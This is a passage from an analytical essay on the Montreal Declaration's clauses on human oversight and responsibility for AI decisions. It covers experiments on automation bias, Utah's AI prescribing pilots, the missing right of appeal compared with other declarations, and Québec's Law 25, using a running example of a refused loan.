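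Some organisations that signed the Declaration hold themselves to a stricter standard than clause 9.5 sets. Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, contacted nearly 150 signatories and interviewed about ten. One held that a system's designers should bear every consequence of what its algorithms do. Another, a software company, accepted responsibility for its product's results but thought its own share was small. A third wanted suppliers and users to share responsibility, and hoped to avoid complaints while being prepared for them.

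The first of these organisations put its view into practice in an odd way, with its engineers delegating responsibility to the ethicist who supervised the project from design to launch. This gives one person a clear duty, but it may also let the engineers stop thinking about responsibility. The interviews are weak evidence about signatories in general, because those that agreed to talk were probably the most interested in ethics. Dilhac, who led the drafting of the Declaration, also helped supervise the study.

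### When a second look adds errors

Clause 9.2 assumes that a human final decision protects the affected person. That depends on how often the human improves the result and how often she makes it worse. Suppose a system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but overturns 45 of the 900 correct results. The total rises from 100 errors to 115, of which 70 are old and 45 are new.

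The reviewer catches 30% of the errors and overturns only 5% of the correct results, which is not especially careless. But there are nine correct results for every error, so she introduces more errors than she corrects. Review reduces the number of errors only when *c* ÷ *o* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*, where *e* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *o* is the share of correct results she overturns. Here *c* ÷ *o* is 6 and would need to be more than 9. The same reviewer would reduce errors if the system got more than one case in seven wrong.

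| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | About 48 | About 83 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |
| 490 | 147 | About 26 | About 369 |

At these rates, review helps only if the system gets more than about 143 cases in 1,000 wrong. Requiring human review is therefore most useful for bad systems, and can do harm as systems improve unless the reviewers improve too.

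A simple count of errors also gives every error the same weight. The 30 errors that the reviewer corrected might be refusals of people who would have repaid, and the 45 she added might be loans to people who will not repay. The bank would lose money, but fewer people would be wrongly refused. Someone who cares mainly about the applicants could reasonably prefer the resulting 115 errors to the original 100, although applicants who received loans they cannot repay might disagree.

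### Experiments on people who check AI

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. Green surveyed 40 policies that prescribed human oversight (41 in the final version) and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people could not provide the oversight the policies required. Second, the policies therefore gave a false sense of security, because an agency could adopt a faulty algorithm and cite the human reviewer as the safeguard. The review predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, so newer experiments are a better guide to how people check today's systems.

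The most studied danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions for labelling data. When participants had to supply a correction for each AI error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate than those who favoured automation.

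The finding about corrections matters for clause 9.2. Requiring an officer to write out her reasons whenever she overrules the system may discourage her from disagreeing when she should, if agreeing takes only one click. Many organisations would still think the rule prudent. A bank could instead ask for a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees, but few would choose this, probably because it would take more time.

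People can also discount correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification on their own, then received a suggestion attributed to an AI and could change their answer. The researchers counted switching from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion as automation bias, and found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two groups. Both groups were significantly more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

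The invented reviewer has the same weakness, since she did most harm by overturning correct results. But the experiment tested people who had already committed to an answer, and they may be more stubborn than an officer who sees the system's proposal first. It also measured only one form of automation bias, following bad advice, and not failing to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm.

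Review worked much better in an experiment on a legal task. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, as often happens in debt cases. A reviewer has to check whether the claimant met each legal requirement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People working with the assistant closed this gap on most requirements, and even did better than the assistant alone. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

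The legal task was well suited to human review because it broke one judgment into separate requirements, each of which a person could check against the documents. A loan officer can likewise check whether the debt in a file belongs to the applicant. But she has no document that shows whether the applicant will repay, so she cannot check the score the same way.

The work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is harder to check than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people verifying such work. Participants using an existing display that listed every step missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve,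 so measuring only speed and confidence would have overstated the interface's benefit.

The results of these experiments on human review are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by working quickly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that most experiments use artificial tasks and that research on real workplaces is only beginning.

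A bank's loan officers might do better than the online workers because they are experts, but an officer with a large pile of files and a target for clearing them has some of the same incentives. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's observation that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Reviewing 1,000 applications takes one person 50 hours at three minutes each, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each. The longer reviews would remove much of the saving that led the bank to buy the system.

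### What would make a decision free and informed

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, which organisations can improve. Clause 9.2 calls for a "free and informed" decision, which suggests that reviewers need the authority to overrule the system without being penalised, as well as training, time and access to the whole file. Some laws now impose duties of this kind.

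Training should cover where the system fails as well as how to operate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance, and notes that their early experiences with it strongly affect how they use it later. A bank could start new officers on old applications with known outcomes, including some the system got badly wrong. The report also recommends making people think slowly and deliberately, which requires more time per file.

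Better information can also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with AI recommendations, and explanations about fairness made their decisions fairer. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This measure is crude because agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a bias. Organisations that use it to judge real systems face the same problem.

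Green proposed moving the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. A bank, for example, could run a trial on old applications that compares the system alone, the officers alone and both together. The trial would measure the two rates that determine whether review reduces errors, and the bank could drop or redesign the review if it increased them.

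This is a stronger reply than better training alone because it tests whether the safeguard works instead of assuming that it does. It also supports *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), which warns that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default answer for AI in American government. But institutional oversight cannot completely replace individual decisions. Even if a trial showed that the system alone makes the fewest errors, an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt would still need a person to look at it.

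### How other declarations word human control

The guidelines from the European Commission's expert group are more flexible than the Declaration. They allow several kinds of human oversight and acknowledge that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. They sensibly call for more testing and stricter governance when humans can exercise less oversight over a system. Under these guidelines, a bank could let its system refuse loans on its own if it tested and supervised the system more thoroughly, but clause 9.2 of the Declaration would not allow this, because a loan decision can wait for a human.

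UNESCO's Recommendation also allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, but holds that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. States should ensure that responsibility can always be attributed to a person or to an "existing legal entity", which would include the bank and so avoids the awkward wording of clause 9.1. The Recommendation's definition of human oversight includes public oversight as well as individual checks. The Recommendation is slightly weaker than the Declaration on killing, because it reserves life and death decisions for humans only "as a rule".

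The Universal Guidelines are the most favourable to the applicant. They give all individuals "the right to a final determination made by a person", with no exception for time or circumstance, whereas the Declaration places a duty on whoever makes the decision. The Universal Guidelines also make institutions responsible for their AI systems' decisions, and have no equivalent of clause 9.5. Neither text describes what the person making the final decision must know or be able to do, although the Declaration comes closer with "free and informed". Having a human make the first decision is separate from asking for a new one after a refusal.

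### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in the US state of Utah reduces human involvement in stages as evidence about the system accumulates, much as the European guidelines would suggest. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the approval on 5 October 2026. Adults scan their faces with a phone app from Nolla Health, a New York company, and answer questions about their medical history. The company's AI can then prescribe a cream or other topical treatment for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, adds that the app refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

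ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages as the company describes them.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Approval |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Review afterwards |
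| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Review of a sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes closer supervision with a different structure, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In both accounts, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first stage.

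According to the company, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is much better than removing the physicians on a date fixed in advance, but meeting either safety target proves less than it seems to. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of patients. With 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. The real risk for a mild acne cream is probably far lower, but the pilot is too small to show that.

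The agreement target has the same weakness as the measure in the parole experiment. Physicians see the AI's prescription before they approve it, so some of their agreement may come from automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Nolla Health could get a more meaningful figure if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

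The third stage can still reveal faults that affect many patients. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one in 100 was wrong, a random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one error, and the next month's sample would give another chance. But a patient with a wrong prescription would have only a one in ten chance of being in the sample. Otherwise, she would depend on noticing a side effect or contacting a physician through the app, which the company says patients can do at any time.

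The later stages are hard to reconcile with clause 9.2 if acne treatment affects a patient's quality of life, as it surely can. Physicians have time to make the final decision, because they do so in the first stage. The company's best argument is that many patients have no doctor nearby and may get no treatment without an AI's prescription. If "circumstance" includes a shortage of doctors, the English clause might permit the pilot. That argument is more convincing for a patient in a remote town than for one who could see a dermatologist next week.

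The state's decision to start with low-risk treatments is sensible, and the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, was more contentious. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. By July the board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Nolla Health worked with the state's medical board before its own launch.

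Utah's contract with Nolla Health also differs from clause 9.5 on responsibility. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. The company's terms of service may not exclude its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs, and there is no exception for a system that has proved reliable.

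The contract stops the company from signing away its liability, but it doesn't determine when the company is liable. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. Discussing Doctronic, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, said it was unclear whether the company behind an AI would have the same responsibility (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). She said the courts had not decided the question, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

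## Appeal: what the Declaration leaves out

A loan applicant who thinks the bank made a mistake will usually want it to review her file again before she thinks about blame or compensation. None of the Declaration's ten principles gives her a right to that review. The Declaration's generality doesn't fully explain the omission, because it includes clauses as specific as those on cruelty to robots and recycling electronic equipment.

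### The nearest passages

The words "appeal", "complaint", "redress" and "remedy" don't occur in the principles of Université de Montréal's English text. The French version, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018), adds nothing about appeal or redress. It never uses *recours*, the usual legal term for a way to challenge a decision, although the related verb appears twice, referring to the use of AI. *Réparation*, which can mean compensation, appears once, in a clause on repairing hardware.

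The closest wording is in the introduction, where the list of people the Declaration addresses includes anyone who wants "to be able to contest bad or unwise approaches". In English, a bank's way of scoring applicants could perhaps count as an approach. The French refers to contesting the *orientations* of AI development, meaning its general direction, which fits a campaigner against facial recognition better than an applicant the bank has refused. In both languages, the passage only describes possible readers and doesn't require anyone to answer them.

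Clause 5.2 would give the applicant the reasons for her refusal, which she would need for an appeal, but it doesn't give her anyone to appeal to. Clause 5.6 lets citizens deliberate on the objectives and limits of public AI systems, so it doesn't cover a private bank. Even at a welfare agency, citizens could use it to debate how a system should treat people in general, but not to reopen one person's case. Clause 3.6, on control over personal data, would support a request to correct a wrong entry in her file, but the bank could correct the entry and still uphold the refusal.

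### Whether the right follows from other clauses

A defender of the Declaration could argue that a right of appeal is implicit in its clauses on justification and responsibility. The argument would run like this:

1. The bank owes the applicant its reasons.
2. It owes them so that she can judge whether they are good reasons.
3. Human beings are responsible for the refusal.
4. Whoever is responsible for a decision must reconsider it when the affected person shows that the reasons were bad.
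5. The applicant therefore has a right to make the bank reconsider.

Clauses 5.2 and 9.1 support steps 1 and 3, though the doubts about their wording remain. Step 2 is plausible, but reasons can also serve other purposes, such as helping her do better next time.

The argument fails at step 4, which the text doesn't support. A literary jury is responsible for its choice of winner and may publish its reasons, but the losing authors can't make it vote again. Responsible people may have to take the blame, pay for the damage or resign, even if nobody changes the result. Clause 5.2 compares the bank's system with a human decision-maker, but only to set the form of the justification.

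Even if we accept step 4, step 5 does not follow. The bank might owe the public a duty to correct bad decisions, but it could fulfil that duty by checking a sample of refusals every quarter, without ever reading a letter from an applicant. Under a right of appeal, an applicant's request would start the review.

Clause 9.2 is more useful to her if the system refused her with no officer involved. In that case the bank has not yet made the final human decision that the clause requires, and she can ask for it. But that would be her first proper decision, and once an officer has made it, the clause offers her nothing further. The bank might cite the word "final" against her, although the word most likely refers to the last step inside the bank.

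The preamble provides another argument for appeal, because it presents the principles as a framework for promoting internationally recognised human rights, which include a right to an effective remedy for violations. An applicant whom the bank refused because of her ethnicity could use that argument, but one with a clerical error in her file usually could not, since nobody has a human right to a particular loan.

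A signatory could have no appeal procedure without breaking any of the Declaration's 62 clauses, though taking autonomy and responsibility seriously would give it good reasons to set one up.

### Appeal and its neighbours

Suppose the debt in the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. She could respond in several ways, but only some could get her the loan.

When the bank corrects its data, it deletes the debt from the file, but the refusal stands unless someone decides again. A person who complains to a regulator asks it to find out whether the bank broke a rule. The regulator may fine the bank or order it to change its practices, but it often leaves the individual decision alone. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The court generally sends an unlawful decision back to that body instead of making a new one, and the procedure is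 not normally available against a private bank.

In an appeal, the applicant asks for the refusal to be reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. A remedy is what she gets if she succeeds, such as a new decision or compensation for the higher interest she paid to another lender.

A bank could easily offer one of these and call it another. For example, a web page headed "Appeal this decision" might accept only corrections to an address or a date of birth. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) guard against this by defining contestability as the ability to challenge a decision *effectively*. The obstacles they list include too little information about the system, technology that is hard to understand, and weaknesses in the right to contest, in law and in practice.

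### Rules, standards and grounds

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, including those of private companies. They based it on due process, the legal tradition that people facing a serious decision are entitled to a fair procedure. The right would supplement the assessments and audits of whole systems that proposals in the United States mainly relied on.

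They sorted ways of contesting decisions along two axes. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation standard states that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to others. Along the other axis, some designs concentrate on procedure, and others also establish substantive rights, which give people grounds on which to win. For the bank, the four combinations might look like this:

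| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The applicant has 30 days to object, and the bank has 14 days to answer | The same deadlines apply, and the bank must withdraw a refusal that rests on wrong data |
| **Standard** | The applicant may contest the refusal | The applicant may contest a refusal that is unfair |

A standard can cover banks, hospitals and schools in one sentence, but it may leave the organisation whose decision is being challenged to write the appeal procedure. A rule is easier to use and enforce, but an applicant with a good case may lose because they missed a deadline by a day.

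The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the existing processes that Kaminski and Urban examined, shows that detailed rules can work for large numbers of small disputes. Customers generally have 60 days to dispute a credit card bill in writing, and they can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The law lists what counts as a billing error. Loan refusals are also numerous and fairly similar, so a rule with stated grounds would suit them better than a general standard. But judging a refusal would be harder than checking whether a charge is the customer's, because a lender has to predict whether someone will repay.

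The grounds for appeal matter most when the system works as intended. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne research magazine, asks on what grounds anyone could contest a decision if the algorithm followed its programmed process. If people could appeal only on procedural grounds, the bank could answer every appeal by confirming that it had added up the points correctly.

An appeal also depends on several earlier steps. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a model by Lyons and others with six steps, in order: the decision, notice of the decision, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review. The Declaration covers notice of the decision in clause 5.8 and the explanation in clause 5.2. It does not cover the other three steps after the decision, so an applicant could learn that a system refused her and why,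 but not that she could contest the refusal.

### The refused loan under two appeals

The applicant scored 34 in the points table and needed 60. Suppose the debt that lowered her score by 15 points belongs to someone else with the same name. She also lost 12 points for her short time in her current job, which is misleading. She has done the same work for eight years, but the payroll records show a new job because another company took over her employer last spring.

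| Design choice | Weak appeal | Strong appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The applicant, using an online form | The applicant, or an adviser acting for her |
| To whom | The team that runs the scoring system | An officer who took no part in the refusal and can grant the loan |
| By when | She has 7 days; the bank has no deadline | She has 60 days; the bank has 14 |
| With what information | The most important factors | Her file, the points for each factor and the changes that would reverse the result |
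| What the reviewer decides | Whether the system calculated the score correctly | Whether the bank should lend, deciding afresh |
| What happens meanwhile | The refusal stands | The bank marks the refusal as disputed and keeps its loan terms open |

In the weak appeal, the team recalculates the score, gets 34 again and confirms the refusal. If the bank also let her correct her data, deleting the debt alone would still leave her short of 60. Her employment record is already accurate, because she does work for a new company. In the strong appeal, the officer disregards both deductions, reaches 61 and approves the loan.

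Deciding afresh takes longer, and an officer may make exceptions for applicants who write persuasive letters. A review limited to errors applies the same criteria to every file, but it cannot help someone whose circumstances those criteria don't cover. The bank could combine the two by checking for errors first and then asking whether the file leaves out something that should change the result.

The choice of reviewer matters because an officer reviewing her own refusal may be reluctant to admit a mistake. An officer in another department avoids that problem but still works for the bank. An outside body would be more independent, though it would know less about lending and probably take longer. For most loans, review by a separate officer, with a second appeal to an outside body, seems a reasonable compromise.

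The applicant also needs to know what she has to prove. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the burden of proof should fall on the organisation operating the system. The bank would then have to show that the debt was hers, which is easier than her proving that it was not. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that people need explanations both of individual results and of why an organisation developed and deployed a system. With an explanation of the second kind, the applicant could question why the bank uses length of employment at all.

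What happens during an appeal can matter as much as its result. An applicant who wins a loan appeal after four months may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. For someone living on welfare payments, even a few weeks can be too long. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before officials cut off welfare benefits. A bank can't reasonably pay out a disputed loan while the appeal is pending, but it can keep the offered interest rate open.

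### What other declarations provide

Four of the texts that preceded or followed the Declaration refer to challenge, redress or remedy. As worded, some would give the applicant more than others.

| Rank | Text | Key wording | What it gives her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNESCO Recommendation | Submissions to a staff member "able to review and correct the decision" | Reasons, and a person with the power to change the result | Deadlines, independence and what happens meanwhile |
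| 2 | Toronto Declaration | "meaningful, effective remedy and redress" | A process for redress, with appeal and judicial review behind it | What happens to mistakes that involve no breach of human rights |
| 3 | EU expert group's guidelines | "the ability to contest and seek effective redress" | A general claim to challenge the decision, and an identifiable organisation to challenge | Who reviews it, and how |
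| 4 | OECD Principles | "enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its outcome" | Information for a challenge | Whether anyone has to consider it |

UNESCO's Recommendation comes first because it meets the basic definition of an appeal. The applicant can put her case to a designated person at the bank who can correct the refusal. The clause concerns decisions affecting people's "rights and freedoms", so a bank could argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary loan refusal. The Recommendation also calls on states to investigate and redress harms caused by AI systems.

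The summary of Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* describes human rights law as a foundation that includes "means for remedy". Under the full text, companies should consider clear, independent and visible processes for redress. It ranks above the European guidelines because it describes part of the process, whereas the guidelines call for accessible mechanisms without specifying any. The guidelines would rank higher for the applicant with her namesake's debt, since nobody discriminated against her. If the bank refused her because of a postal code that was a proxy for ethnicity, the Toronto text might be the most useful of the four.

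The OECD wording in the table dates from 2019. The 2024 revision refers to challenging an AI system's "output" instead of its "outcome", and more clearly describes a duty to provide information. In both versions, the clause is part of the principle on transparency. A bank could comply by giving the applicant the information she needs to object, even if it never read her objection.

None of the four sets a deadline or specifies whether the reviewer decides afresh. They are standards in Kaminski and Urban's sense, so the bank would design much of its own appeal process. But each contains wording that an applicant could quote when asking for an appeal. The Declaration is weaker than all four on this point, though it is more detailed than most of them on reasons.

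### What people value in an appeal

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations, human oversight and appeals affected the perceived fairness of a loan refusal. Of the 279 people recruited online, 267 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis. Each participant read about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had refused her a loan for either a holiday or a home.

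The researchers varied whether the bank explained the refusal and whether a human oversaw the system. They also varied whether Kim could contest the decision, contest who or what had made it, or do neither. Participants rated the fairness of the information and of the procedure separately, on scales from −3 to 3.

| What the bank added | Main result | Size of the effect (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
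| An explanation | The information seemed fairer | 0.22 |
| A way to contest the decision | The procedure seemed fairer | 0.14 |
| Human oversight | No evidence that the procedure seemed fairer | Below 0.01 |

Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in the ratings a factor accounts for, after setting aside what the other factors explain. By convention, 0.14 is a large effect. In a further test, the results for human oversight were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. A one-point rise in the rating of the procedure went with a rise of 0.87 in the overall fairness rating, compared with 0.27 for a one-point rise in the rating of the information.

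On this evidence, the Declaration includes human oversight, which made little difference to perceived fairness, and omits appeal, which made a clear difference. But in their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and 47 wanted a chance to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person. The experiment's human overseer also had a smaller role than the human in clause 9.2, looking for the system's mistakes rather than making the final decision.

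Appeals did less to improve ratings of whether Kim had a voice. The average was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when she could contest the decision and −0.65 when she could contest the decision-maker. Ratings of her influence over the result were also negative in every version. Participants apparently understood that an objection might be ignored.

Offering an appeal also had about the same benefit whether or not the bank explained its refusal. This is odd, because an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused has little to put in her objection. It suggests that people may give a bank credit for offering an appeal before considering whether they could use it. A bank could exploit this by advertising a weak appeal process.

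The experiment measured the impressions of people reading about someone else's loan. They typically spent less than eight minutes on it, had nothing to lose, and never went through the appeal. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier, less encouraging study by Vaccaro and others, in which none of the tested appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and others, 2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also judged human review with participation to be the fairest.

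In a later online study, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people also want human review because they see human reviewers as easier to influence. They found that participants with a stronger desire to control their lives had a stronger preference for human review. An applicant with a misleading employment record needs to influence the reviewer, but so does one who wants the reviewer to overlook a debt she can't afford. A bank should therefore judge its appeals by how many wrong refusals they correct as well as by applicants' satisfaction.

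### Who would use it

The main objection to relying on appeals is that they mostly help people with time, confidence and some knowledge of how institutions work. The applicant has to open the letter, understand it, suspect a mistake, find the form and write a convincing objection, perhaps in her second language.

An invented example shows the strength and limits of the objection. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 appeal, as do 90 of the 900 it refused correctly. The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 30% of the wrong decisions she sees and overturns 5% of the correct ones.

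| | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 1,000 refusals | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| She reviews only the 130 appeals | 12 | 4 or 5 | About 93 |

Appeals work better here because applicants are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Wrong refusals make up 10% of all refusals but 31% of those appealed. This advantage depends on applicants being able to tell that the bank made a mistake. If they appealed at the same rate whether or not the refusal was wrong, the reviewer would again add more errors than she corrected. Good explanations therefore make appeals more accurate as well as easier to write.

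Suppose that 50 of the wrongly refused applicants live in a wealthy district, where 30 of them appeal, and 50 live in a poor one, where only 10 do. The other 60 never appeal. The reviewer corrects nine refusals in the wealthy district and three in the poor one. Both districts now have fewer wrong refusals, but they started with equal numbers, and the wealthy district now has 41 while the poor one has 47.

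The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify refusing them to the 40 who would use them. A bank could also make appeals easier by printing the form on the refusal letter, accepting objections by telephone and paying for independent advice. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people affected by automated decisions wanted help understanding them, support in contesting them and a clear allocation of responsibility. An applicant who worked through a refusal with a debt adviser would get much of that help and support.

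Collective challenges could help people who would never file their own. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems, along with other ways for people to use their individual rights together. A tenants' association, for example, could challenge the postal code deduction for a whole neighbourhood. It could combine evidence from many refusals, whereas a single applicant who lost 3 points would struggle to show a pattern. But an association might choose cases that suit its campaign, and a change in the scoring rules would come too late for someone who needed the loan last month.

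One person's appeal can also help others if the bank follows it up. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that challenging a single decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. When the officer discovers that last spring's takeover made long-serving employees look like new ones, the bank can search its records for other applicants from the same company and reopen their applications without waiting for them to ask.

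## Binding rules in Québec and Canada

Since 22 September 2023, people in Québec have had legal rights when a computer system alone makes a decision about them. The rights come from Law 25, a 2021 statute that rewrote much of the province's privacy law. According to its explanatory notes (Publications du Québec), the law sets duties for companies and public bodies and revises the powers of the Commission d'accès à l'information, the privacy regulator, which also signed the Declaration. Law 25 added the new rights to two older statutes, one covering companies and the other public bodies.

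Banks in Canada fall under federal jurisdiction, so a bank might dispute that a provincial privacy statute binds it. A Québec credit union could not make that argument. Suppose, then, that the loan applicant applied to a credit union instead, that it uses the same points table as the bank, and that its system refused her with no employee involved.

### What a company owes her

Section 12.1 of Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) applies when a company uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of that information.

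| What the credit union must provide | When | What it means for her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the decision was automated | With the refusal at the latest | A sentence in the letter |
| The personal information it used | If she asks | Her income, debt, employment dates and postal code |
| The reasons, and the principal factors and parameters | If she asks | Debt and short employment, and arguably the points for each |
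| Word of her right to correct the information | If she asks | She can have her namesake's debt removed |
| A chance to submit observations to an employee who can review the decision | No time stated | She can explain that another company took over her employer |

The statute's wording on reasons is very close to clause 5.2 of the Declaration, but it also lets her ask for the personal information used in the decision. That information has to include her postal code, which a list of principal factors would probably leave out. She still would not learn how much her postal code counted, but she would know to ask about it.

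The right of correction alone would not get her the loan, because she can't use it to change an employment record that is accurate but misleading. For that she needs the provision in the last row of the table, and an employee willing to disregard both deductions.

Section 11 of the Act also requires a company that uses personal information to make a decision about someone to ensure that the information is accurate and up to date at that time, and to keep it for at least a year afterwards. The credit union may already have broken the law by relying on somebody else's debt, and the evidence should still exist when she complains. If the mistake came from a credit reporting agency, sections 71 and 78 require the agency to keep its reports accurate and to have a procedure for correcting them. She should use that procedure too, so that the next lender doesn't find the same debt.

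The timing of the notice is a weakness. DataGuidance's *Amendments adopted PL 64* reproduces the changes legislators made to Law 25 while it was a bill. The draft section on public bodies required notice at or before the time of the decision. The final version lets them wait until they announce the result, as section 12.1 does for companies. Earlier notice would have let the applicant mention the takeover before the system scored her file and before anyone had a refusal to defend.

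### The employee who only approves

The credit union could try to avoid section 12.1 by having an officer approve every refusal the system proposes, then arguing that the decision was no longer based "exclusively" on automated processing. If the argument succeeded, the applicant would lose all five entitlements in the table, even if the officer had spent only four seconds reviewing her file.

The provincial government has published a helpful answer for its own sector. Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels* is a guide to section 65.2 of the access to information statute, the counterpart of section 12.1 for public bodies. It gives officials four questions to settle whether the section applies:

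1. Is someone making a decision about a natural person?
2. Will the decision affect that person, for example by refusing a grant, a loan, a job or a place at a school?
3. Does the decision use personal information?
4. Does it rest exclusively on automated processing, meaning that no human intervention has any real effect on it?

If the answer to any question is "no", the section does not apply to the decision. The fourth question closes much of the gap, because an officer's approval has no real effect if she would have approved whatever the system proposed. The guide is not a court ruling and it concerns public bodies, but the two sections use the same key phrase, and it would be strange for that phrase to protect a student refused by a university but not a borrower refused a loan.

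Someone still has to prove that the officer had no real part in the decision. The share of proposals she overturns is ambiguous evidence, since an officer who never disagrees may be careless or may be working with a very good system. The time she spends on each file, the documents she can open and her authority to reject a proposal are better evidence. An applicant can't see any of these. If the credit union tells the applicant that an officer refused her, or doesn't mention the system at all, she has no reason to suspect that section 12.1 applies.

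The regulator is in a stronger position because it can open an inquiry on its own initiative, demand documents from anyone and send inspectors to the premises. Section 81 also allows anonymous complaints, and the Act forbids reprisals against anyone who complains in good faith. These protections may matter most for the loan officer, who knows best whether her approval is a formality.

Real human involvement creates a different difficulty. If the officer studies the file and takes the score into account, the decision is clearly not exclusively automated, so section 12.1 does not apply. The applicant can still see and correct her data under the general rules, but she has no right under this section to the factors behind the score, which is a poor result when the score persuaded the officer. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* points out that European law has a similar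 threshold, so European courts have had to deal with the same problem.

### Whether observations amount to an appeal

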